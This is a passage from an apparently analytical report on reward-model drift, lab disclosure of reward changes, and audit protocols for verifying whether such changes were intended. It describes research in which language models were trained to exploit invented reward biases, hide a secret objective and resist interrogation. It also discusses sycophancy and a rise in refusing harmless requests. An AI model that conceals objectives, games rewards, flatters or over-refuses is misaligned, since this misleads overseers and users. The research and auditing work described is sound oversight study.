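A policy can also be too consistent to learn from a new reward. GRPO learns little when all the responses in a group take the same position. Liu and colleagues started from models with different political leanings and tried to restore an even balance. For some of these models, no mixture of data worked if the training included GRPO, but repeating ordinary fine-tuning worked for all of them.

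A reward model that gives responses nearly equal scores slows training, even if it ranks them all correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, the minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in the scores, so if the variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, the minimum rises tenfold. The variance also depends on the policy, so a change to the reward model that barely affects a small test policy might still affect the one a lab plans to release.

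### Rules for acceptable drift

A lab could forbid any unexplained change larger than run-to-run variation. It could apply this rule without agreeing on which traits are bad. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) describes a precedent in which companies try to reduce "churn", meaning changes in a model's predictions that don't improve accuracy, because churn disrupts the systems built around the old model.

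This rule sets a looser limit when training is noisier. With five copies and a standard deviation of 7.2 points, as in the Ties domain, a new version's score could move by more than 20 points without crossing the usual threshold for significance. Random changes can also do harm, because the policy trains on one particular copy. If that copy happens to reward flattery, users will get flattery, even if the change arose by chance. The rule also doesn't prevent slow drift over several releases.

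Another approach sets a tolerance for each trait according to how harmful it is. A lab might allow a shift of 10 points towards list formatting but only 3 towards flattery. The lab then needs to know only what the chosen copy rewards, not why, and can find out by testing that copy on enough pairs. Suppose the new version switches towards the flattering response in 100 of 1,000 pairs and away from it in 40. The rise is 6 points, with a margin of error of 2.3, so it clearly exceeds the 3-point tolerance.

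With only 100 pairs, the margin would be 7.2 points and the same rise would not be statistically significant. A lab that treated "no significant change" as a pass could pass almost any change by running a small test. The lab should instead have to show that the whole range of plausible values for the change lies within the tolerance.

Tolerances don't help with traits that nobody has listed, such as goblin metaphors. It is also hard to predict how much behaviour will change for each point of drift. A lab can get a rough estimate before training by sampling many responses from the current policy, using each version of the reward model to select the best response in every group of 16, and comparing the two sets of selections.

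A stricter rule would accept only changes the lab declared in advance. If the lab says how much it wants to reduce the reward for long answers, reviewers can recognise that change and question the rest. But retraining nearly always has side effects, such as the shift against coherent responses that Revel and colleagues found, and a new base model may bring many more changes that nobody could have listed. Labs could also get around the rule by declaring something as vague as "more helpful answers", and a declared change can still be bad.

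Finally, a lab could ignore the reward model and judge only the trained policy, since that is what people use. In their study of alignment tampering, Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. Using these models to select the best of several answers still made "AI" more common, because the policy's better answers contained it. Comparing reward models would not have revealed this problem, which is a good reason to test the policy.

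But the lab can test the policy only after paying to train it, and the test can miss problems too, as OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update did. A flawed reward that does little harm to one policy may also do more harm to the next.

None of these rules is enough alone, but each suits a different decision. A lab can use run-to-run variation to choose which changes to investigate. It can use tolerances based on harm to decide whether to train on the new reward, and as part of that decision compare declared changes with the size and direction it predicted. It then needs to test the trained policy separately before release.

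### When the old reward was wrong

A limit on change assumes that the old version is a good standard. Suppose people prefer the flattering response in 40% of pairs and the old reward model prefers it in 50%. A new version that prefers it in 44% and one that prefers it in 56% have both moved six points, but the first has removed more than half of the error and the second has increased it. A rule that allowed only a three-point shift in either direction would reject both.

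It makes more sense to measure how far each version is from people's judgements as well as from the other version. This also shows when a lab has overcorrected. At 34%, the new version would again be six points from people's judgements, this time because it penalised flattery too much.

Existing reward models have errors large enough that leaving them uncorrected would do harm. A limit on drift could preserve the bias towards length that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured, or the very low scores for some minority groups that Christian and colleagues found in their earlier study.

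Waiting can also make a fault harder to correct. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a model that already leaned strongly towards one party usually needed more data from the other side to become balanced. Training with DPO on a balanced dataset left models close to where they had started. If a lab fixes its reward model after several releases, the policy may keep the old behaviour, especially if each new policy starts from the last one.

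Frequent corrections have drawbacks too, because each can introduce side effects, and several at once make a problem harder to trace. This is a reason to test corrections carefully and introduce them separately where possible, but not a reason to keep a reward known to be wrong.

### Who should set the limits?

People's judgements are a useful standard only when people broadly agree. If reward models are meant to match people's preferences, and people prefer flattery 40% of the time, it matters whether everyone is nearly indifferent or 40% of people like flattery and the rest dislike it.

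*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot tell these cases apart. It also notes that even well-funded projects collect at most a few hundred thousand judgements, far too few to represent billions of users and situations. On this view, a single limit on change for everyone makes little sense, and a lab should check whether a new version has moved away from what each person or group wants.

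Personal limits would work well for tone or length. They are harder to defend for requests that could hurt other people, and for flattery, which can lead people to make worse decisions even if they enjoy it. Annotators in the MultiPref dataset often had opposite overall preferences but mostly agreed about harmlessness, which suggests that shared limits are more realistic for harm than for style.

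Liu and colleagues take a different position on political and social questions, where they consider it desirable for a model to have no systematic preference between groups of people. This gives a clear target, but someone still has to choose the groups. Their study compares pairs of groups defined by party, education or religion, and a model balanced between two parties may not be balanced between two religions.

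Labs have a strong claim to set the limits on acceptable change, because they know what they meant to change and have the models and data to test it. But they also benefit when users enjoy a model, which gives them a reason to tolerate flattery. An outside body would not have that conflict, but it would need access to the reward models and would have its own views about which values deserve protection. One compromise is for outsiders to set limits for serious harms and for labs to set the rest, then publish and justify them.

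It is unclear whether any lab or standards body has published a numerical limit on reward drift. OpenAI's statements about the GPT-4o update list problems that can now block a launch, but not how far a reward may move. One lab's limit might not suit another, because the same six-point rise could have almost no effect on a policy's behaviour under a strong penalty but dominate it under a weak one.

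## What do labs put on record about changes in what they reward?

Telling an intended change in reward from an accidental one requires a record of what the lab meant to change. Labs publish a lot about how they want their models to behave and how each new model differs from the last, but very little about what they reward, and much of that came out after something went wrong.

### How a lab wants its models to behave

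Developers around the world have begun to publish "model specs", documents that describe how their models should behave (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, 2026). OpenAI's Model Spec has a public version history. OpenAI put the text on GitHub and said it would publish new versions there without a blog post for each one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and a copy of later entries in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* list five updates between September 2025 and October 2026.

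OpenAI announced its latest revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. It also changed some default behaviours and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz had a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts made for *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Outsiders can't compare OpenAI's old and new rewards in this way.

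A change to the Spec doesn't show that the reward changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and leaves out the training recipe on purpose. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, but parts of the Spec describe what the models already do. A new rule may therefore come before or after the matching change in reward. Training can also accidentally teach a model to break the Spec, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that when the October version came out, OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect it.

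The version history still helps in comparing reward models because it suggests where to expect changes. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If OpenAI then retrained a reward model to match, many of the flips should be on prompts with such premises. A large number of flips on recipe prompts would need another explanation.

One part of the Spec concerns training directly. OpenAI states that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A new reward signal that favoured longer conversations could break this commitment without any change to the Spec. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and people from many departments approve the final text, but OpenAI doesn't describe this process as applying to its reward signals.

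Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Turning explanations into a reward requires many further decisions. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, could greatly change the reward they built from this constitution without changing its text.

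### How each model differs from the last

Release notes are the most frequent public record of changes, but they seldom explain how developers made them. On the day of the October Spec, OpenAI updated a version of GPT-6 in ChatGPT to be more concise and less flattering. Releasebot's copy of the entry does not give a cause, which could have been a change to a reward signal, the fine-tuning data or the system prompt. OpenAI's entries from May 2025 to November 2026 describe many such changes in tone and length, but none names a reward signal. OpenAI had already admitted that its notes on the GPT-4o update did not contain enough information.

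Some entries distinguish what OpenAI intended from what happened. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve response length, but its monitoring tools detected an increase in flagged content. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally reduced a model's thinking time on one setting while deliberately reducing it on two others, and it reversed the accidental reduction. Neither entry reveals anything about how OpenAI trains its models, and a lab could describe a change in reward just as briefly.

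Labs publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that seven of nine providers publish numerical safety results and six compare them across versions. For example, Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives the change in refusal rate since Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 compares that model with earlier Opus models over more than 200 pages.

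These comparisons are between models, not between the rewards used to train them. If a new model refuses more often, the cause could be a retrained reward model, a heavier weight on safety or new fine-tuning data, and readers cannot tell which from the refusal rate alone. Abraham and Bucknall did not examine what system cards disclose about reward, so their study does not show whether any lab has published a comparison of two reward versions in a system card.

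The clearest public statements about reward come from reports on failures. OpenAI identified the feedback signal behind GPT-4o's sycophancy and the personality signal behind its models' frequent mentions of goblins, and Anthropic disclosed that its reward function had been exposed to some chains of thought. Labs chose to publish these accounts after finding a problem, so they don't cover changes in reward that nobody noticed or that a lab fixed quietly.

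### How complete are the public records?

Two 2026 studies measure how well labs disclose changes, although neither is about rewards. Abraham and Bucknall looked for what they call silent updates, which are changes to a deployed system that affect users but have no matching public disclosure. They scored nine providers on 29 questions, such as whether a provider documents changes to existing versions and whether outsiders can link a safety test to a specific version.

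| Provider | Points | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62% |
| Cohere | 22 | 63% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54% |
| Google | 18 | 49% |
| xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek | 15 each | 41% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34% |
| Meta | 8 | 22% |

Most providers could earn up to 37 points. Cohere and AI21 could earn up to 35, because questions comparing a chatbot with the version sold to developers did not apply to them. One researcher scored the providers, and the other checked the evidence.

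Eight of the nine providers keep public release notes, but fewer than half document changes in how versions already in use behave, and only two flag changes that affect safety. DeepSeek served a series of different models under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months, though it listed them in its release notes. No provider lets an outsider confirm that the model it serves is the one it tested. Anthropic comes closest, because it names the fixed version it evaluated.

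A provider could comply fully with the disclosure rules Abraham and Bucknall propose without disclosing anything about its rewards. The rules would cover changes to parts of a deployed system, including system prompts, safety classifiers and tools. Reward signals are not on the list because they act before deployment. Providers would also have to report behaviour that drifts past a threshold, but they could do so without disclosing the cause.

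*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studied safety frameworks, in which labs commit to testing for dangerous capabilities and say what they will do if they find them. Zhu collected the public versions from twelve developers, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions, and traced individual commitments through 12 of those pairs. In eight, the developer had published its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement.

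Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. For 64% of them, readers could not have learned from the developer's account that the specific commitment had changed and in which direction. This figure includes changes described only in general terms, and 30% of the 392 were not described even in general terms. Across all 12 pairs, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where there was an account, 70% of these changes were undisclosed by the standard used for the 64% figure, compared with 52% of changes that strengthened a commitment.

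Language models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed on whether an account had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%.

Zhu's results suggest that a record of a reward change is more useful when it itemizes what changed. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to omit less, while length made less difference, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that removed a numerical example, a doubling in the rate of progress, from one threshold. A lab that announced "improved tone" after retraining its reward model would be equally hard to hold to account. A list of traits, with the old and new bias strength for each, would show readers which traits had changed and in which direction.

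### What open developers publish

Skywork gave a much fuller account of the change between the first two releases of its reward models. The developers said what they had removed from the training data and why, and published test scores for both versions. They did not predict how the model's preferences would change, but both models are public, so outsiders can look for changes themselves, which they cannot do for GPT-4o's rewards.

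Even open developers do not always keep up their documentation from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored documentation on 24 questions about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Developers who share training code and data, or enough information to reproduce the work, averaged 16.1 points, while those who release little beyond the weights averaged 5.2. Part of this gap follows from how the groups are defined, because some of the questions are about code and data.

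The score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between consecutive releases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. The score could stay the same even when what the developer disclosed had changed. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two open models, both scored 17, but each model's documentation met three requirements that the other's missed. The study leaves out reinforcement learning and preference training, so it doesn't show whether records of rewards follow the same pattern.

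### Proposals for recording the reward itself

The most detailed proposal comes from Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*. A Reward Report is a document that developers update for as long as a system is in use. It has six sections:

- basic details of the system
- what the developer wants to optimise, and why
- who the system affects, and how they can contest its decisions
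- how the reward and the training work
- test results
- plans for maintenance, including a changelog.

An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presents the idea as a companion to datasheets for data and model cards for models. Gilbert and colleagues argue that a new model card for each release would not be enough, because model cards don't record why developers chose to optimise what they did or what evidence would change their minds. They regard the changelog as the main difference, since each entry has to explain, in light of earlier reports, what prompted an update.

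Several of their questions are relevant to drift. Developers have to explain how they scaled and combined the terms of a reward. They also have to list which measures are in the reward and which matter for oversight but were left out, with a reason for each omission. OpenAI's launch tests did not track sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Answering the question about omitted measures might have led someone to ask why, but only if the person filling in the report had thought of sycophancy.

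Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report with the developers of BlenderBot 3, a 2022 Meta chatbot that learned from users' feedback. The report includes practical questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model and who can veto its public use. But the template does not call for scoring the same responses with the old and new rewards, so developers could complete a report and still miss a flip in what they reward.

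In their survey of reward models for reasoning, Liu and colleagues recommend treating everything that shapes the reward as part of one specification, including rubrics, prompts, rules for checking answers, thresholds, and the methods for normalising and combining scores. They advise developers to document and version these together with the reward model. Where a grader generates its own criteria before scoring a response, they suggest keeping those criteria too.

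This advice would cover changes in the mixture of signals or in a pass mark, which a record of the reward model alone would leave out. The Nerdy signal shows why the record should also state which prompts each signal applies to.

### A sample entry

The entry below is invented. It records a reward model that a lab retrained because the old version favoured padded answers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
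| Versions | RM-14 → RM-15, with a hash of each file |
| Purpose (written before training) | Stop rewarding padding |
| What changed | 12,000 new preference pairs, from labellers told to ignore length |
| What stayed the same | Base model, other reward signals, weights, thresholds, choice of prompts |
| Expected effects (written before training) | Preference for the padded answer falls from 60% of probe pairs to 45–50%; no other listed trait moves by more than 3 points |
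| Test results | Padded answer preferred in 47% of pairs; on 2,000 held-out pairs, 118 fixed and 95 broken |
| Unexplained differences | Preference for refusing harmless requests rose from 12% to 17% of 1,000 pairs (margin of error 1.7 points); five retrained copies of RM-14 ranged from 11% to 13% |
| Decision | Do not train the next release on RM-15 until the rise in refusals has an explanation |
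| Approver | Head of post-training, after review by someone outside the team |

The preference for padding fell as forecast, but the rise in refusals did not match the forecast. Even the low end of its plausible range, 3.3 points, is above the limit, and the rise is well outside the variation between copies of the old version.

One possible cause is that refusals tend to be short. RM-14 may have scored helpful answers higher partly because they were longer, an advantage they lost when the lab removed the length bias. The lab could test this by pairing each refusal with a helpful answer of the same length. If RM-15 still favours refusals more than RM-14 did, length does not explain the change.

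The lab has to write the purpose and the expected effects before it trains the new version. Otherwise, it could describe whatever happened as intended, including the refusals. The hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, identifies which version the lab tested, because changing the file changes the code. Abraham and Bucknall found one company, Replicate, that already identifies the models it hosts by hash.

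### What the law asks for, and who can see it

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring labs to document what they reward. Its Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and main design choices, including what the model is designed to optimise for. Providers must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they do not have to publish it. The documentation form in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes the same item, and companies that sign the Code agree to keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after a model goes on the market.

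The AI Office could therefore ask for two versions and compare them. But a lab could answer the question about optimisation with "helpfulness, correctness, safety and user satisfaction", which would have fairly described GPT-4o's rewards both before and after the April 2025 update. The answer would be much more useful if the lab named each signal and gave its weight.

Other duties concern safety frameworks. As Zhu explains, companies that sign the EU Code must review their framework at least every twelve months. They must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their framework. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. These frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a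 lab could make its reward model favour flattery without having to revise one.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and the direction of each change, because a justification can explain why a document changed without listing everything that changed. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to rewards, but they would have to define a material change. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current rules use words like "material" and "substantial" without clear thresholds for behaviour.

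| Record | Who can see it |
|---|---|
| Model Spec, constitution | Anyone |
| Release notes, system cards | Anyone |
| Reports on reward failures | Anyone, if the lab decides to publish |
| Safety frameworks | Anyone; the AI Office also receives updates under the EU Code |
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Internal record of a reward change | The lab, and anyone it chooses to show |

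### Reasons for secrecy

OpenAI says it leaves its training methods out of the Model Spec because they may change even when the behaviour it wants does not. That is sensible for a document about behaviour, but somebody then has to record changes in method elsewhere, because the Spec will not show an accidental change in reward.

Labs also have commercial reasons, because preference data and rubrics are expensive to produce and a competitor could copy them. But the sample entry contains neither, so it would be of little help to one. Meta's researchers have gone further and published the weights of three reward signals used in an experiment on a live chatbot.

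If a lab publishes exactly how it measures a trait, the measurement could become less reliable. Abraham and Bucknall raise this problem for their own proposal, since providers could tune their models to pass known tests while the models' behaviour changes in untested situations. They suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones. A lab could likewise publish the result for each trait but keep the test pairs private. It could also leave out users' conversations, which it would have good reason to protect anyway.

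The hardest objection to answer is that honest records could be used against the labs that keep them. A lab that reported an unexplained rise in flattery would attract bad press and perhaps a lawsuit, which it could have avoided by never testing for flattery. Mandatory publication could therefore discourage labs from testing. Requiring every lab to test for the same short list of traits would reduce this problem, and so would letting labs file the full record confidentially with a regulator and publish a summary later. The regulator would still need a way to check that the record was true.

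## How could an outsider check that a change was intended?

An outsider checking a lab's record of a reward change has to find out both what changed and what the lab meant to change. The released language models give a rough idea of what changed, but they can't show what the lab intended. An auditor who can examine the lab's reward models, data and records can learn much more.

### Working backwards from two releases

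The formula for the best policy under a reward also works in reverse. Suppose a lab trained its new model from its old one and reached the best possible policy. Rearranging the formula gives the reward:

r(x, y) = c(x) + β · log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)),

where c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. This is the implicit reward, the reward that would turn the old model into the new one. Suppose the old model gives each of two answers about descaling a kettle a probability of 0.3, and the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.1. With β at 1, the implicit reward favours the first answer by log 2 − log ⅓, or 1.79 points.

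The meaning of the result depends on how the lab trained the new model. If training started from the old release, the implicit reward estimates the new reward itself. If the lab instead trained both releases from one base model with the same β, the base model cancels out:

β · log(π_new / π_old) = r_new − r_old + c(x).

In that case the result is the drift. Outsiders often don't know which case applies. They rarely know β either, so they can compare the sizes of different changes but can't express them in points of reward.

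Rare tokens cause a practical problem. If the probability of a scrap of computer code rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion, its log ratio is 6.9. If "Freedom" rises from 0.2 to 0.6 as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, its log ratio is only 1.1. A ranking by log ratio would put the code far above "Freedom", although neither model would ever write it. In their study of biases from pretraining, Christian and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

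½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is the old probability and q the new one. "Freedom" now scores 0.44, and the code scores about 0.000000003.

To test this mixture-weighted score, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then checked which of eight candidate measures put those ten words at the top. Four did so on new questions in the same chat format as the training data. In a different format, the mixture-weighted score and one other measure did best. They chose the mixture-weighted score because swapping the two models only reverses its sign. However, the planted change was extreme, and a real update might be much harder to detect.

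The weighting also hides changes in anything that remains rare. If "goblin" rises from 1 in 100,000 tokens to 1 in 10,000, its use has grown tenfold, but its score is less than 1/3,000 of the score for "Freedom".

The weights are too small to be practical for whole responses, because any particular long response is very unlikely. An outsider can instead draw half the responses from each model and average the unweighted log ratios. This has the same effect as the weighting, because responses then appear in proportion to their average probability under the two models.

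*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to look for rarer changes. It runs a model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web text and compares their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. At each position it lists the 100 or so tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token makes the list. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may favour "cake" slightly even in text about something else, and the count adds up these small increases. The method found more relevant tokens than an earlier one based on internal activations, even when the researchers diluted the fine-tuning data with twice as much ordinary text.

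### Why a changed model does not prove a changed reward

Successive releases often behave differently. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three generations each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on truthfulness, fairness and safety. They used five sets of 200 questions with three prompt formats. From one generation to the next, scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points. Chance variation in the answers alone would have moved them by about 2.2 points. Nearly half of the changes (47.5%) were for the worse. Qwen's truthfulness score fell from 51.3% to 24.7% in one step, while Mistral's stayed within about a point across all three generations.

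The models were small, and four of the five tests were altered versions of the standard ones. The study also can't show why the scores changed, because developers changed the pretraining data, the fine-tuning and sometimes the model's size between generations. Any of these could change a model's answers even if the reward stayed the same.

The implicit reward has the same limitation, because the formula attributes every difference between two models to a reward. The Gemma model that favors authority has an implicit reward for "obedience", but Christian and colleagues made it by fine-tuning on examples, without a reward model. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor after OpenAI had removed the signal that rewarded mentioning them. A reward can also change without much effect on the model. Bhatia and colleagues trained a model on opposite labels and saw almost no shift in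 its stance on immigration.

Outsiders may not be able to run these comparisons on closed models. The mixture-weighted score and *Diff Mining* need probabilities or logits for the whole vocabulary, which a closed service may withhold. *Diff Mining* also needs both models to divide text into the same tokens. The tests that Fan and colleagues used need only written answers.

For one-word answers, sampling can partly replace the missing probabilities. If a service returns "Freedom" in 240 of 400 answers, its probability is 60%, give or take 5 points. Words too rare to appear in such a sample have little effect on the mixture-weighted score. Sampling works only if the service doesn't alter the probabilities when it samples. The outsider also needs answers from the old model, which may be impossible to collect after the lab retires that model.

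### What each kind of access allows

An auditor with access to the reward models doesn't have to infer the reward from a policy. Each further kind of access lets the auditor answer a different question.

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on chosen inputs | Which tested traits gained or lost reward | Changes in traits that nobody tested, and the causes |
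| Weights of both versions | The same without showing the lab the tests, plus results from gradient searches and feature comparisons | What in training caused a change |
| Preference data, rubrics and training code | Whether new labels, a new rubric or a new base model caused it | What the lab wanted |
| Decision records and interviews | What people at the lab asked for, and when | Aims that nobody recorded or disclosed |

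An auditor can run counterfactual probes and count flips with scores alone. If the lab combines several signals, the auditor needs each signal's score and weight, and the rules for which prompts it applies to.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months, costs perhaps $300,000–$600,000 and relies largely on what the company says about its training. An audit at the second level takes months and costs $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff and examine records of decisions and some of the training data, which can expose carelessness but probably not sophisticated fraud. The third level gives auditors the weights of every model and the authority to examine anything for several years. The fourth is meant to detect deliberate deception, even by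 a well-resourced company. Either of these last two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the lowest level could be achieved immediately and expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year. Checking whether a reward change was intended would need at least the second level, because the check depends on training data and records of decisions.

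### An experiment on what access is worth

In 2025, Anthropic ran a game to see whether auditors could find a language model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents that described the biases as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model then exploited the other five too. The researchers also trained it to hide what it was doing.

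Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The times in the table are how long a team took to discover that the model knew about the invented biases.

| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Found | 10 |
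| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Not found | Over 70 |

Team 1 looked at which sparse autoencoder features were active on a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", and one of those features led the team to the made-up documents. Team 3 never used the weights. It got the model to write out hidden plans and noticed that they mentioned reward models. It was about to search the training data for such mentions when another search turned up the documents. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

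The training data therefore seems to have mattered more than the weights. But the data was unusually helpful in this game, because about 1 document in 10,000 stated the biases outright. In real preference data, a bias towards chocolate would appear only as a pattern in people's choices. The teams also differed in size and experience, and Team 4 consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic, so one game with four teams can't separate the effect of the data from the effects of these differences.

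Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a replica of Anthropic's model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. After they trained it to resist questioning, automated interrogation almost never got it to mention the biases. Two kinds of indirect prompt that had sometimes worked on Anthropic's model also failed. A sparse autoencoder feature was active when the model exploited a bias, but it was also active on chemistry terms. The researchers did not run a new game to test whether auditors would notice the feature.

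Kocher and colleagues then compared this model with the original Llama. Without using the training data or looking inside either model, *Diff Mining* found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. These tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", the name of a programming language. When run on Spanish or multilingual text, the method found colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish. An earlier version to compare against might therefore have helped Team 4 considerably, if the team could also have seen both models' logits.

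Someone who didn't know the biases would still have had to work out that "Kotlin" referred to a bias against a particular way of writing Kotlin code. The tokens may also reflect the made-up documents rather than the later training to exploit the biases. The auditing game and the replication both tested whether people could find biases in a policy, so neither shows how well an audit of two reward models would work.

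### An audit in five steps

An audit of a reward change could combine these kinds of access as follows:

1. **Commit.** Before training, the lab writes a list of intended changes, with a reason and an expected size for each. It gives the auditor a hash of the list, which will later prove that the lab has not edited it. Adding some random text to the list before hashing prevents anyone from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the hash.
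2. **Test.** The lab trains the new version and fixes it by giving the auditor a hash of the file. The auditor then runs secret tests on both versions, having chosen them without seeing the list.
3. **Match.** The lab reveals its list. The auditor looks for listed changes that did not happen and for unlisted changes that did.
4. **Trace.** The auditor looks for the cause of each unlisted change in the labels, the rubric, the base model or the random seed, mainly by retraining with one of them changed at a time.
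5. **Resolve.** The lab explains each unlisted change or corrects it, and the auditor tests the corrected version.

In an invented case, a lab wants to reduce the reward for flattery. It collects 20,000 new preference pairs and also moves to a new base model. In its sealed list, the lab predicts that the new reward model will prefer the flattering answer in 35% to 40% of pairs, down from 50%, and that no other trait will move by more than 3 points. The auditor tests 40 traits with 1,000 secret pairs each. These are three of the results.

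| Trait | Old version prefers it | New version prefers it | Matches the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 50% | 38% | Yes |
| List formatting | 71% | 72% | Yes |
| Advice to see a doctor | 70% | 52% | No |

Retrained copies of the old version score the advice to see a doctor higher in 68–72% of pairs, so the fall to 52% is not due to the seed. The auditor trains two more reward models to separate the effect of the new labels from that of the new base model.

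| | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 70% | 54% |
| New base model | 69% | 52% |

The labels account for about 16.5 of the 18 points. The auditor searches the new pairs and finds 900 on medical topics. When only one of the two answers in a pair advised seeing a doctor, labellers rejected that answer 74% of the time. Their instructions told them to mark down answers that avoid giving a straight opinion, a rule meant to discourage flattery. Retraining the reward model without the 900 pairs brings its preference for advice to see a doctor back to 68% and leaves its preference for flattery at 39%.

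The auditor now knows the cause but still has to find out whether the lab intended the change. The instructions do not mention doctors, and nothing in the lab's messages or meeting notes suggests that anyone wanted less medical caution, so the auditor concludes that the change was probably an accident. A memo asking for fewer referrals to doctors would have shown that the change was intended but undeclared, which is a more serious finding.

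The lab rewrites the instructions and has the 900 pairs relabelled. If the lab had decided it liked the change, it could have added the change to the list for the next version, with a reason that reviewers could challenge. The auditor writes new medical pairs for the next test because the lab now knows about the old ones.

### Did the lab train on the model it supplied?

A lab could give the auditor a harmless reward model and train its policy on another, or supply the wrong file by mistake. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed claims about a model's data, code and settings. The claims include the hash of the finished file, so nobody can attach them to a different file. But the signature proves only that the lab made the claims, not that they are true.

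A simple check is to rescore part of the lab's training log. During reinforcement learning, the lab records every response with its score and seals the log. The auditor then rescores 500 random entries with the supplied reward model, allowing for tiny rounding differences. If another model produced 1% of the scores, and those scores differed by more than rounding error, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. However, the lab could have invented the whole log, so the auditor also needs evidence that the recorded scores were used to train the finished policy.

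Researchers have built tools that could help. In *OVIG* (2026), whoever trains a model commits to a record of the run, and a committee then repeats randomly chosen parts. Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with a hash of the data, and repeats a random 1% of the updates. In tests, it caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace enough training data to poison a model. Training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system, for language models with up to 2 billion parameters spread over two chips. The practical version relies on a disguised program on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume the developer cannot alter or imitate that program.

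This approach suits the training of a reward model, because the preference pairs exist before training starts. Training a policy is harder to verify, because the policy generates its own training data during training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that this conflicts with the randomised data order that some verification methods require. It also warns that a developer could submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values prepared earlier, so an auditor would have to read the code as well as rerun it. To repeat a reinforcement learning update, the auditor would also have to recompute the rewards, which would directly test whether the supplied reward model had produced them.

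Checks like these need planning before training begins. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that statistical tests on a finished model cannot reliably show whether it was trained on a particular record. It therefore has the developer commit to the data beforehand.

### Did the intention come first?

A sealed list proves that the lab wrote it before a certain date, but the lab could already have secretly trained the new version, measured what changed and listed the results as intentions. To prevent this, the auditor can wait until the list is sealed, then give the lab a random number that it must use as its training seed. Repeating part of the run would show whether the order of the data matched that seed. If it did, the lab must have trained this version after sealing the list.

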